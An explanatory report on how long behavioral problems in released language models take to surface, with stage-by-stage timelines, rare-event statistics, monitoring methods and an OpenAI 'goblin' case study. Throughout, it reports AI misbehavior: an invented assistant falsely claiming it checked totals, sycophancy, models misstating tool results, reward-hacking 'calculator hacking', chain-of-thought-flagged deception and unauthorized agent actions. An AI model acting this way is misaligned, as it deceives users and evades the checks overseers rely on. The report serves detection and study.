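# How long it takes to discover a behavioral problem in a released language model: occurrence, noticing, attribution and disclosure

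## The four stages between release and public knowledge

Developers test a language model before release for errors and for unwanted behavior such as flattery, deception or dangerous advice, but the tests miss some problems, which then appear in ordinary use. The discovery delay is the time from release until the behavior is publicly known and correctly attributed. A single figure for that delay doesn't show how much of it each stage took. Two months may pass because the behavior is rare, or because it happens every hour and users take it for their own mistake.

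An invented case shows how the four stages differ. On March 3 a developer releases an updated model in its office assistant. On March 5 a user asks the assistant to check the totals in a spreadsheet. The assistant replies that it has checked the totals and they are correct, though it has checked nothing, and the user believes it. The same thing happens to other people for two weeks. On March 19 an accountant adds up a column herself, finds the total wrong and writes about it on a forum, where the first people to reply blame her file. The developer's support staff receive a few similar messages and file them with the usual complaints. On April 14 an engineer runs the accountant's request through the old model and the new one, keeping everything else the same, and only the new one falsely claims to have checked the totals. The developer publishes an account of the problem on April 28.

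The public learned of the problem 56 days after the model's release. The behavior first occurred 2 days after release, and someone noticed it 14 days later. Finding the cause took another 26 days, and public disclosure came 14 days after that.

### What a released system consists of

Users reach a model through several layers, and a fault in any of them can look like bad behavior by the model. The innermost layer is the model weights, the numbers learned in training. The serving layer is the hardware and software that run the model and return its output. It routes each request to a machine and compiles the model into instructions for a particular chip. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reported that Anthropic had traced a spell of poor answers from its Claude models to bugs in this layer, which at Anthropic spans three hardware platforms. The product layer is the application around the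 model, including its default settings, its memory of earlier conversations, the tools the model can use, and the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

Developers check a new version with evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, meant to stand in for real use. They may then run an A/B test, in which they give the new version to a small share of users and compare them with the users who keep the old one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. All of these measure whether people like an answer, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is good. The false assurance about the spreadsheet would probably score well, since a user who believes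 the totals are right has no reason to click thumbs-down. OpenAI wrote its account after evaluations and an A/B test had both favored an update that turned out to flatter users.

### The event that ends each stage

Each stage runs from the previous event to the one that closes it, so five dates are enough to describe a case.

| Event | What has to happen | In the invented case | Records that could date it |
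|---|---|---|---|
| Release | A model, a model update or a change to the product around it reaches users | March 3 | Deployment log, release notes |
| Occurrence | The released system shows the behavior for the first time, whether or not anyone sees it as wrong | March 5 | Stored conversations |
| Noticing | A person or a monitoring system first recognizes an instance as a possible problem | March 19 | Forum post, support ticket, automatic alert |
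| Attribution | Someone establishes that the behavior is real and which part caused it: the model, the software around it, or the user | April 14 | Internal ticket, notes of a controlled test |
| Disclosure | A first public account lets outsiders know of the behavior and its cause | April 28 | Dated blog post, paper or status page |

The records vary considerably in quality. Nobody writes down an occurrence when it happens, because nobody yet knows that anything is wrong. An engineer finds the date later by searching old conversations. If the developer has deleted them or promised customers not to read them, the earliest available instance shows only that the problem began no later than that date. Similarly, a forum post shows only that its writer noticed the problem no later than the date of the post, since the writer may have had doubts for a week before posting.

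The date of attribution is usually the hardest for an outsider to get, because the evidence for it sits in internal tickets. The event itself is fairly definite, and normally involves deliberately reproducing the behavior under known conditions, then changing one part at a time and comparing the results. Some companies publish enough to date it roughly. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on the company's public status page, includes a September 12 message that engineers had identified the causes and a September 17 notice that a technical account had been published.

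Disclosure requires making public both the behavior and its cause. The accountant wrote in her forum post that something had gone wrong with one spreadsheet, and readers could reasonably conclude that the fault was hers. Her post therefore marks the date of noticing but does not end the discovery delay, and neither does a public account that attributes the behavior to the wrong component.

Developers and regulators already collect some of this material for other purposes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information used to monitor released systems into data on how customers integrate and use a model, data on use inside particular applications, and data on impacts and incidents. The first two kinds can help show when a problem first occurred. Incident data begin only at the noticing stage, because someone has to notice a problem before reporting it.

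### When the order breaks down

A release can be a change to the product around a model as well as the launch of a new model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three such changes to Anthropic's programming assistant, all made without changing the model's weights. One lowered the default for how much the model reasons before it answers. Another added a single instruction to the system prompt to make answers shorter; Anthropic withdrew it four days later because it hurt coding quality. Time to discovery is counted separately for each change. A model that people have used for a year may be running under a system prompt that is two days old, and their experience is then a poor guide to how the two behave together.

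Gradual rollouts make the starting date ambiguous. The OpenAI update took two days to reach everyone, and some changes reach only part of the traffic for much longer. Counting from the day the first users receive a change gives a fixed start, but outsiders may not know that day because developers do not announce every change. OpenAI did not proactively announce its update, which it had expected to be subtle.

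A user may also notice a problem long before the developer does. The accountant noticed on March 19, and nobody at the company looked into it until April. Under the definitions above, those weeks belong to attribution, which can therefore be long for two different reasons. Either the report never reaches anyone able to investigate it, or investigators have the report and cannot find the cause. A good reconstruction of a case gives the date the developer began to investigate, if any record survives.

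Noticing can come before release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had remarked before the launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off. If the true dates are used, the interval from occurrence to noticing is then negative and the interval from noticing to attribution is longer, but the four intervals still add up to the whole delay. Setting the negative number to zero would break the sum and hide that someone had spotted the problem early. A stage can also take zero days, as when an outside researcher isolates a cause and publishes it the same day. Stages overlap when a model has several faults at once, since engineers may have traced the first while users are only beginning to notice the second.

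Repair is separate from these four stages and can happen at almost any point in the sequence. A developer that sees complaints rise after an update can restore the previous version immediately and work out the cause later.

Some problems are never publicly disclosed. The user on March 5 might have been the only one ever to ask for that check, or the forum thread might have ended after three replies. A developer might find the cause, correct it and publish nothing. Collections of public cases leave out such problems because they have no disclosure date, so averages from those collections probably understate the delay.

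The discovery delay matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of how AI developers apply the method, cites earlier work that found it in use in six British industries. Part of the evidence can be a model's own record in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, under which it counts in a system's favor if user reports and monitoring of past deployments "show no significant evidence of unexpected value alignment failures". The value of such a record depends on how long problems take to discover. On April 13, the developer in the invented case could have cited 41 days of use without a confirmed problem, although the model had been giving false assurances for 39 of those days. A clean record is evidence against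 problems that would have surfaced in the time it covers, but only weak evidence against slower ones. Later sections quantify this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which argues for adopting the method, leaves open when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment.

### The precedent in outbreak surveillance

Epidemiologists have split delays this way for more than a decade, for similar reasons. An outbreak spreads before anyone recognizes it, the first cases look like ordinary illness, and authorities who learn of it may not tell the public. On February 11, 2003, China's health ministry reported 300 cases of the respiratory disease SARS to the World Health Organization (WHO). *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* recounts that the ministry later acknowledged the outbreak went back to November 16, 87 days earlier. That total does not show whether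 doctors were slow to recognize the disease or officials were slow to report it.

Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, studied the outbreaks in WHO's public bulletins from 1996 to 2009. The median time from an outbreak's estimated start was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to the first public communication. Both intervals shortened over the period. With each later starting year, the chance that a still-undiscovered outbreak would be discovered on any given day rose by 7.3% (a hazard ratio of 1.073), and the equivalent chance of public communication rose by 6.2%. The regional results were less uniform. In the Eastern Mediterranean, communication showed a statistically significant improvement but discovery did not.

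Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended the series to 347 outbreaks and found a median of 20 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication. The medians were 5 and 19 days in the Western Pacific, and 13 and 15 days in South-East Asia. Subtracting one median from the other does not give the exact median delay between discovery and communication, and the South-East Asian figures rest on about 25 outbreaks. But the contrast is large enough to suggest that most of the delay came after discovery in the Western Pacific and before it in South-East Asia. Training doctors in early recognition would have saved little time in the Western Pacific.

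Measuring discovery and communication separately also changed what one could conclude about policy. The revised International Health Regulations, which oblige states to strengthen surveillance and response, came into force in June 2007. Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after that date and found much faster discovery, with a hazard ratio of 1.84, but no significant change in communication. They suggest that communication may be harder to speed up because announcing an outbreak also takes a willingness to expose it and a belief that the announcement will help to control it. It is doubtful that the regulations caused the faster discovery, because when the researchers moved the dividing line to other years, the improvement was largest for 2005, two years before the rules applied.

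Frieden, Lee and colleagues (2021) later turned the intervals into targets. In *7-1-7*, they proposed that health systems should identify every suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, report it to the public health authorities within 1 day, and respond effectively within another 7. They objected that earlier frameworks scored separate components, such as laboratories, and did not measure how fast the whole system worked. According to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, WHO's work programme published in 2025 includes the 7-1-7 target.

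Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Twenty-two events met the target for detection, 29 for notification and 20 for response, but only 11 met all three. Officials then identified what had delayed each stage. For detection, 25 of 41 bottlenecks were in communities and health facilities, and the most frequent was that health workers did not suspect the disease. For notification, the largest share were at district, state or similar level, and the most frequent was that whoever detected the event did not tell the responsible authority. A single figure for the total delay would have combined these different failures in different offices. The findings are only descriptive because the countries chose the events themselves and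 officials assessed their own systems.

Both schemes fit language models imperfectly. They start counting at what this report calls occurrence, because an outbreak has no release date. Neither gives attribution its own interval, although Kluberg and colleagues recorded laboratory confirmation separately. The median time to confirmation was 36 days, longer than the median for public communication, which suggests that the public often hears of an outbreak before a laboratory has confirmed the cause. 7-1-7 also ends with a response rather than with public knowledge, which is where the discovery delay ends.

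Two of its working rules also suit language models. For a disease that is always present at some level, Bochner and colleagues date emergence from a predetermined rise in cases above the usual rate, because the first case is uninformative. Similarly, if earlier versions of a model occasionally showed a behavior, such as falsely claiming to have done a task, it is sensible to date occurrence from a rise above the old rate. The second rule is to record how each date was determined. Uganda's assessment form, which *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024* reproduces, has a column beside each milestone date for officials to explain this.

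## How soon a behavior first occurs

How soon a released model first shows a behavior depends mostly on how often the behavior appears and how heavily people use the service. Suppose the service gives N responses a day and each has probability p of showing the behavior. The behavior then appears Np times a day on average. If responses are independent, the chance that it has not appeared after t days is (1 − p)^(Nt), which is almost exactly e^(−Npt) for small p. Under this approximation, the mean wait for the first instance is 1/(Np) days.

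In a service that gives 10 million responses a day, a behavior with a probability of one in a million per response occurs about ten times a day, and the first instance comes after 2.4 hours on average. If the probability is one in a billion, the mean wait is 100 days. Half of such waits would be shorter than 69 days and one in ten shorter than 11, but one in twenty would be longer than 300. A first instance in the second week is therefore only weak evidence that the behavior is common.

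*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar calculation. If a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, it will produce an average of about one such output a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is 63%.

The largest services run at a much higher volume. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count* reports OpenAI's mid-2025 figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024. That figure is probably too low now. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reported more than 1 billion users in July 2026, and OpenAI has found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If each prompt gets one response, the waits compare as follows.

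| Probability per response | Instances a day at 10 million responses | Mean wait | Instances a day at 2.5 billion responses | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10 | 2.4 hours | 2,500 | 35 seconds |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 10 days | 25 | 58 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 100 days | 2.5 | 9.6 hours |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.0001 | 27 years | 0.025 | 40 days |

N has to be the traffic of the changed version, which may be much smaller than that of the whole service. An A/B test on 1% of ChatGPT's traffic would cover 25 million responses a day. A behavior that occurs once in a billion responses would take 40 days on average to appear, so it probably wouldn't occur during a week-long test.

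When a behavior first occurs also depends on what counts as an instance. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same product of volume and probability to predict failures under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds any failure to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. A broader definition gives a larger p and an earlier first occurrence, so two people can correctly give different dates for the same case.

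### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that every response since release had the same small chance of showing the behavior, but often most responses had no chance of showing it. A behavior may occur only in conversations of several hundred turns, in a language that few users write in, or with a tool that another company has not yet built. For instance, one bug in Anthropic's programming assistant affected only sessions that users had left idle.

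Until the trigger exists, more traffic does not shorten the wait. Suppose a new government takes office 60 days after a model's release. From then on, 1,000 of the service's 10 million daily responses concern that government, and one in 1,000 of those contains the false claim that the old one is still in power. The first such response comes about 61 days after release. Someone who averaged over all the traffic would put p at one in 10 million and expect a wait of one day.

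Instances can also come in clusters. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), which studies how many responses to a prompt a model generates before one is unsafe, notes that a model's outputs are not always independent. If a behavior appears ten times a day on average, but always in runs of 50 within one long conversation, a run starts only once every five days on average. The mean wait is then five days, instead of 2.4 hours if instances were independent. The wait also tends to be longer when a few users account for nearly all the instances.

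Small differences in wording can greatly change how often a behavior like this occurs. Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. A service could answer the original request safely for months, then give a harmful answer when someone phrased it slightly differently.

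N and p also change after release, because developers roll versions out gradually, reroute requests between models and edit system prompts. The expected number of occurrences is then the sum of N × p over every day since release, and the chance that the behavior has not yet occurred is e to the power of minus that sum. At 10 million responses a day, a behavior with a probability of one in 10 million takes one day on average to occur. If the new version gets 1% of that traffic in its first week and 10% in its second, the sum after 14 days is 0.77, and there is a 46% chance that the behavior has not yet occurred.

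p can drift considerably even under one model name. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in OpenAI's ChatGPT traffic. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, but system prompt updates make that comparison hard to interpret.

### Estimating the probability before release

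A developer can forecast N fairly well from the previous version's traffic. Estimating p is much harder, because running tests and counting failures takes a very large number of tests when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator would need 915 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. If the number of tests keeps growing at this rate, ruling out 1 in a million would take about 9 million. A behavior that rare still appears within hours of release if the model produces 10 million responses a day.

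In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to predict behavior in a large deployment from much smaller tests. A query that gets a safe answer once may get an unsafe one on the thousandth try, so they estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the share of sampled outputs that would show the behavior. This gives a number for every query, even when no output in the test showed the behavior. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the task is to predict how high those probabilities will be among, say, 100,000 queries after testing 1,000.

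The shape of the curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability q into a score ψ = −log(−log q). They assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three forms to which the extremes of many distributions tend. The logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is then approximately a linear function, aψ + b. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, set the share to 1/n, and solve for the score that about one query in n will exceed.

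In an invented example, one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 has a probability of at least about 10^−2.7, and one in 100,000 has at least about 10^−1.8, or roughly 1 in 60.

The fitted curve also gives the chance that at least one of n responses shows the behavior, 1 − ∏(1 − qᵢ). This is the most useful output for estimating when the behavior first occurs, because it equals the chance that the first instance appears within n responses.

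The main experiments used machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. For the chance of at least one instance in up to 500,000 responses, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20. When that chance is small, the expected wait is off by the same factor, so if the forecast is 100 days, the true expected wait could be five.

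There are other reasons for caution. Most of the results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other wording, although a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers also produced good forecasts. The longest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to one day of ChatGPT traffic takes more than six. The test and deployment queries came from the same synthetic source, so the experiments don't cover new kinds of use. The method also can't forecast a behavior that nobody has thought to look for.

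Work in 2026 has addressed some of these limits. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of a single sentence. They alter a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original was to give it. The results matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it on fairly small models answering single questions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model so that Gumbel-tail forecasts of its worst results become more accurate.

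Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, try to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, so far in models with one to four layers. They report that some earlier methods often find no triggering input and return an estimate of zero, which would imply an infinite wait, while another tends to overestimate. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a method that needs no access to a model's internals, and they tested it on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But their probabilities are for artificially generated prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates in deployment. These probabilities can help to compare two models, but they can't be used as p in 1/(Np).

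Williams and colleagues avoided that difficulty by using real traffic. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next response, and used automatic graders to count misbehavior. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final predictions after the launch but before seeing the outcomes. Across all 20 categories, those predictions were not significantly more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

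The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the measured rate was 35.2. At either rate, a model producing 10 million responses a day would show the behavior within ten minutes of release, so the error would hardly affect the date of the first instance. An error that large would matter for much rarer behaviors, but the method can't measure those. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

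### Dating the first instance from logs

Engineers can search old conversations for a behavior only after someone has described it. They write a grader for it, run it over stored conversations, and look for the earliest confirmed match. Williams and colleagues did something similar for calculator hacking, which they trace back to GPT-5.1, though they don't give the day it first occurred.

A search of past conversations can date a behavior's first occurrence too late or too early. If a behavior occurs ten times a day and engineers search one conversation in 1,000, they will find an instance about once every 100 days, and the earliest one they find may come months after the behavior began. A grader's false alarms can make the date too early. At 10 million responses a day, a grader that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms a day, compared with ten real instances.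 The earliest flagged response would almost certainly be harmless, so a person has to read the early matches.

Some conversations are not available to search. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT data only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The data excluded temporary chats, business accounts, programming traffic, access through the API (the interface for other companies' software) and anything with a file attached. A behavior that began among programmers would appear in such data only after it had first occurred, or not at all. Calculator hacking would also be hard to recognize in logs that kept the visible answers but not the records of tool use.

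If the developer of the invented office assistant had kept conversations for only 30 days, a search on April 14 would have reached back only to March 15, ten days after the first false assurance. The engineers would also have lost the old model's conversations, so they would have had no baseline for recognizing a rise. If the conversations exist but engineers are not allowed to read them, the developer can sometimes run a grader automatically and look only at the daily counts. The counts can show when a rise began, but nobody can check the individual matches.

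When no logs survive, engineers who still have the old weights and product layer can rerun the model on comparable prompts to estimate p, then add 1/(Np) to the release date to estimate when the behavior first occurred. Public conversations can replace the developer's own prompts. Williams and colleagues found that public conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave rates that were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. For a common behavior, either estimate is accurate enough to place the first instance on the day of release. If the mean wait is 100 days, the 90% range for the first instance runs from 5 to 300 days after release, even if the estimate of p is exact.

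## How long it takes for someone to notice

A behavior can occur thousands of times before anyone recognizes it as a problem. Let q be the probability that a person or a monitoring system recognizes a given instance as possibly wrong. If the behavior occurs Np times a day, someone recognizes an instance Npq times a day on average, and the mean wait from release to noticing is 1/(Npq) days. The behavior occurs about 1/q times for each instance that someone recognizes.

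Even with heavy traffic, a problem can go unnoticed for a long time if q is small. Suppose a behavior occurs ten times a day, so the first instance usually comes within hours of release. Noticing it takes about a day if people recognize one instance in ten, but nearly three years if they recognize one in 10,000. In the invented office assistant case, the accountant noticed 14 days after the first false assurance. If the assistant gave 50 of those a day, about 700 came before the one she noticed, so q was perhaps near 1 in 700, although a single wait is a poor basis for an estimate.

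When two independent observers watch the same traffic, the chance that at least one of them recognizes an instance is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). If users recognize one instance in 10,000 and a monitor recognizes one in 100, the monitor accounts for nearly all the instances that are noticed. q also changes over time, and usually rises sharply once someone has described the behavior in public, because readers then know what to look for.

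### Why users miss a problem

Some behavior is wrong only as a pattern. Suppose an assistant recommends the same hotel chain to everyone who asks. Each recommendation may be reasonable, so q for a single answer is practically zero, and having more people each read one answer doesn't help. Someone has to look at many answers together to notice the problem.

Most users see too few answers to tell whether a new model uses a word more often, and they have none from the old model to compare them with. Suppose the old model used a word once in 1,000 answers and the new one uses it 2.75 times as often. Someone who reads 1,000 answers from the new model will see the word about three times. That is weak evidence of a change, because the old model would have produced three or more by chance 8% of the time. A developer who counts the word in 10 million answers will find about 27,500 uses instead of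 10,000, and chance would move either figure by only a hundred or two.

Sometimes a third party is the first to see enough instances to notice a problem. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the journalist Jason Koebler, who says that ChatGPT increasingly tells people with ordinary technical problems that they have found something newsworthy and that his publication, 404 Media, can help. Because the newsroom hears from many of these people, it can see that the flattering answer is usually wrong, while each of them has seen only one such answer, which might be true.

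Other behavior is wrong in every instance, but users can't tell because they often ask about things they don't know and rarely see how the model arrived at its answer. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 misstated or invented the results of its tools in about 207 of every 100,000 responses. In another 322, it presented a claim as fact even though its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering) indicated that the claim was untrue. At the second rate, a service giving 10 million responses a day would produce about 32,000 such answers. The graders in the study could read the chain of thought, which OpenAI does not show to users in its raw form.

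Users may also like the behavior, as many liked the flattery of the GPT-4o update, which had done well in OpenAI's A/B test. Two of the categories that Williams and colleagues tracked are especially likely to please the user. GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional dependence in 32 of every 100,000 responses and reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5 of every 100,000. Someone who holds such a belief is unlikely to object when a model confirms it.

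A user who notices something odd may take it for a design choice. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a post on a personal language blog, describes how its writer had long noticed how often ChatGPT used the word "gremlin". She assumed OpenAI had done this on purpose to make the chatbot sound young, so she had no reason to report it.

Automated work may have no reader. A model working as an agent carries out a task through a series of actions. It can make hundreds of tool calls in one run, and its user often looks only at the result. If an agent deletes a file it should have kept and the final program still works, q is zero until someone needs the file or reads the log. Even developers sometimes learn of unauthorized agent actions only afterward, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

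### The goblin case

The best-documented example of a behavior that people were slow to notice is a harmless one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) explains why several of the company's models had started filling their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. A single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and no evaluation score fell.

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the company to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look especially alarming at the time, and OpenAI describes no further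 work on it until the following spring.

GPT-5.4 came out around March 5, 2026, and the habit of mentioning goblins became much more obvious. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a user called pants2 complained that the word now appeared in almost every conversation, including three times in one four-message exchange. Time stamps on a copy of the thread date it to about March 10. Nobody who replied treated the habit as a training fault that needed urgent attention. One commenter suggested that goblins were a compact way to describe messy systems, and another that OpenAI had inserted the word as a watermark and overdone it.

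OpenAI's staff noticed the increase too, and this time they compared different groups of users. ChatGPT offered several optional personalities, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of the traffic.

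This concentration helps to explain why so few people complained. Two thirds of the goblin mentions were in replies to users who had chosen a playful style and had some reason to expect them. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports OpenAI's finding that mentions rose 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with the Nerdy personality, but only 64% with the default one. They fell with the Efficient and Professional personalities.

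The system prompt was only part of the cause, since goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI's researchers next examined reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a scoring rule rewards a model's better answers. They used Codex, the company's programming agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. As training went on, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one personality to the whole model, and that training later models on model-written answers had probably helped it spread.

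OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March and later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone knew the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed immediately because they were already familiar with the habit, so q among them was close to 1. They added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to mention creatures unless they were relevant.

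The press began covering the matter because of that instruction. Gizmodo reported on it the day before OpenAI published its explanation, but could not say why the company was so concerned about goblins. It also described a Google employee who had searched the chat logs of his own GPT-5.5 agents and found one that used the word several times in a single day. Mother Jones (2026) later covered OpenAI's explanation. The news stories before it did not end the discovery delay, because they did not give the cause.

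| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Release | About November 12, 2025 | The first day of GPT-5.1 traffic sampled by Williams and colleagues |
| Occurrence | With GPT-5.1's launch, possibly earlier | The rise in OpenAI's word counts |
| Noticing | November 2025 | The safety researcher's request and the count that followed |
| Attribution | Between early March and late April 2026 | The link to the Nerdy personality, then to its reward |
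| Disclosure | April 29, 2026 | OpenAI's account |

The whole delay was about 168 days. Counting from GPT-5.1, noticing took at most 18 of those days. OpenAI says the habit may have begun earlier, and Ace Linguist found "gremlin" in a chat from November 23, 2024, and "goblin" in one from March 27, 2025. Single uses are weak evidence because any model will sometimes produce these words. But she also found "gremlin" quite often in March and April 2025, and if that was already the same habit, noticing took about seven months. Her evidence comes from one person's chat history, and she could not confirm which model wrote the earliest "goblin".

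OpenAI also noticed the problem early, in November, partly by luck. It counted the words because users had complained about a different trait and one researcher happened to remember some goblins. All the internal dates and figures come from OpenAI, which published only relative increases for November, so outsiders can't judge whether its decision not to pursue the matter further was reasonable. It probably was for a harmless word, but a more serious bias could have produced a similar percentage increase.

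### Feedback from users

Feedback buttons can catch problems that nobody at the company predicted, because users can click thumbs-down for any reason. But users click only if they recognize that something is wrong and bother to respond, and a click alone doesn't show what was wrong.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a common procedure for changes to a system prompt. The developer runs its usual tests, then applies the change to 5–10% of traffic and monitors errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. If satisfaction falls, the developer restores the old version. This can quickly catch a change that makes many answers obviously worse.

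A staged rollout is much less likely to catch a subtle problem than an obvious one. Suppose a service with 10 million responses a day sends 10% of its traffic to the new version for 48 hours, or 2 million responses in total. A behavior that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 responses would occur 700 times. If one affected user in 100 recognizes it and clicks thumbs-down, the developer receives seven extra clicks. If users ordinarily click thumbs-down on 1% of responses, the developer also receives about 20,000 other clicks, and that number varies by about 140 through chance alone, so the seven extra clicks would be undetectable in the total.

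Written complaints carry more information, since staff can read them and sort them by subject. They can also lead staff to a problem that the user never noticed. Complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, for example, did not have to mention goblins to start the investigation that counted how often the model mentioned them.

### Automated review of conversations

A developer can also have another model read conversations and mark those that contain misbehavior, which means users don't have to notice it. But like a search of old logs, this usually requires a grader for each kind of misbehavior, so someone must already have described that kind.

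Fixed tests have the same limitation. According to the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built its benchmarks for disallowed content around real cases in which existing models had responded badly, and its deception test used prompts similar to those that had produced deception before. Such tests show whether a known failure has returned, but a new kind of failure affects the scores only if an old prompt happens to trigger it and the grader counts it.

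Before releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI also ran monitors over large samples of live traffic from an A/B test. The monitors read the model's chain of thought and marked 1.6% of the responses from GPT-5.2 Thinking as deceptive. The categories included lying about tools and claiming to work in the background when it wasn't. At 10 million responses a day, that rate would mean 160,000 deceptive responses, most of which would probably look normal to the people who received them.

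OpenAI uses the term "production evaluations" for tests built from representative user conversations. Three of its researchers described these tests in a December 2025 post on the company's alignment research blog, and a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues used a slightly refined version of the post's list of misaligned behaviors. Fixed graders can reveal changes that no user could see. The rate at which the model lied about its tools rose from 65 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 to 207 in GPT-5.4, close to the forecast of 198 based on replayed conversations. Encouragement of emotional dependence rose from 13 to 32 per 100,000, although the forecast was 11.

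Williams and colleagues added an open-ended audit to find behavior that isn't on the list. An automated system reads the replayed conversations and proposes new kinds of misalignment. The researchers then write a grader for each new kind that matters and measure how often it occurs. They repeat the audit on real traffic after release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 as its main evidence that the audit works. In calculator hacking, the model does arithmetic in the browser and passes it off as a web search. This is a form of reward hacking, where a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. A user who gets the right number has little reason to suspect anything. The paper describes calculator hacking as the most frequent misaligned behavior in the releases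 studied, and the only new kind that the company identified in the traffic. The researchers report that their audit would have found it before GPT-5.1's release.

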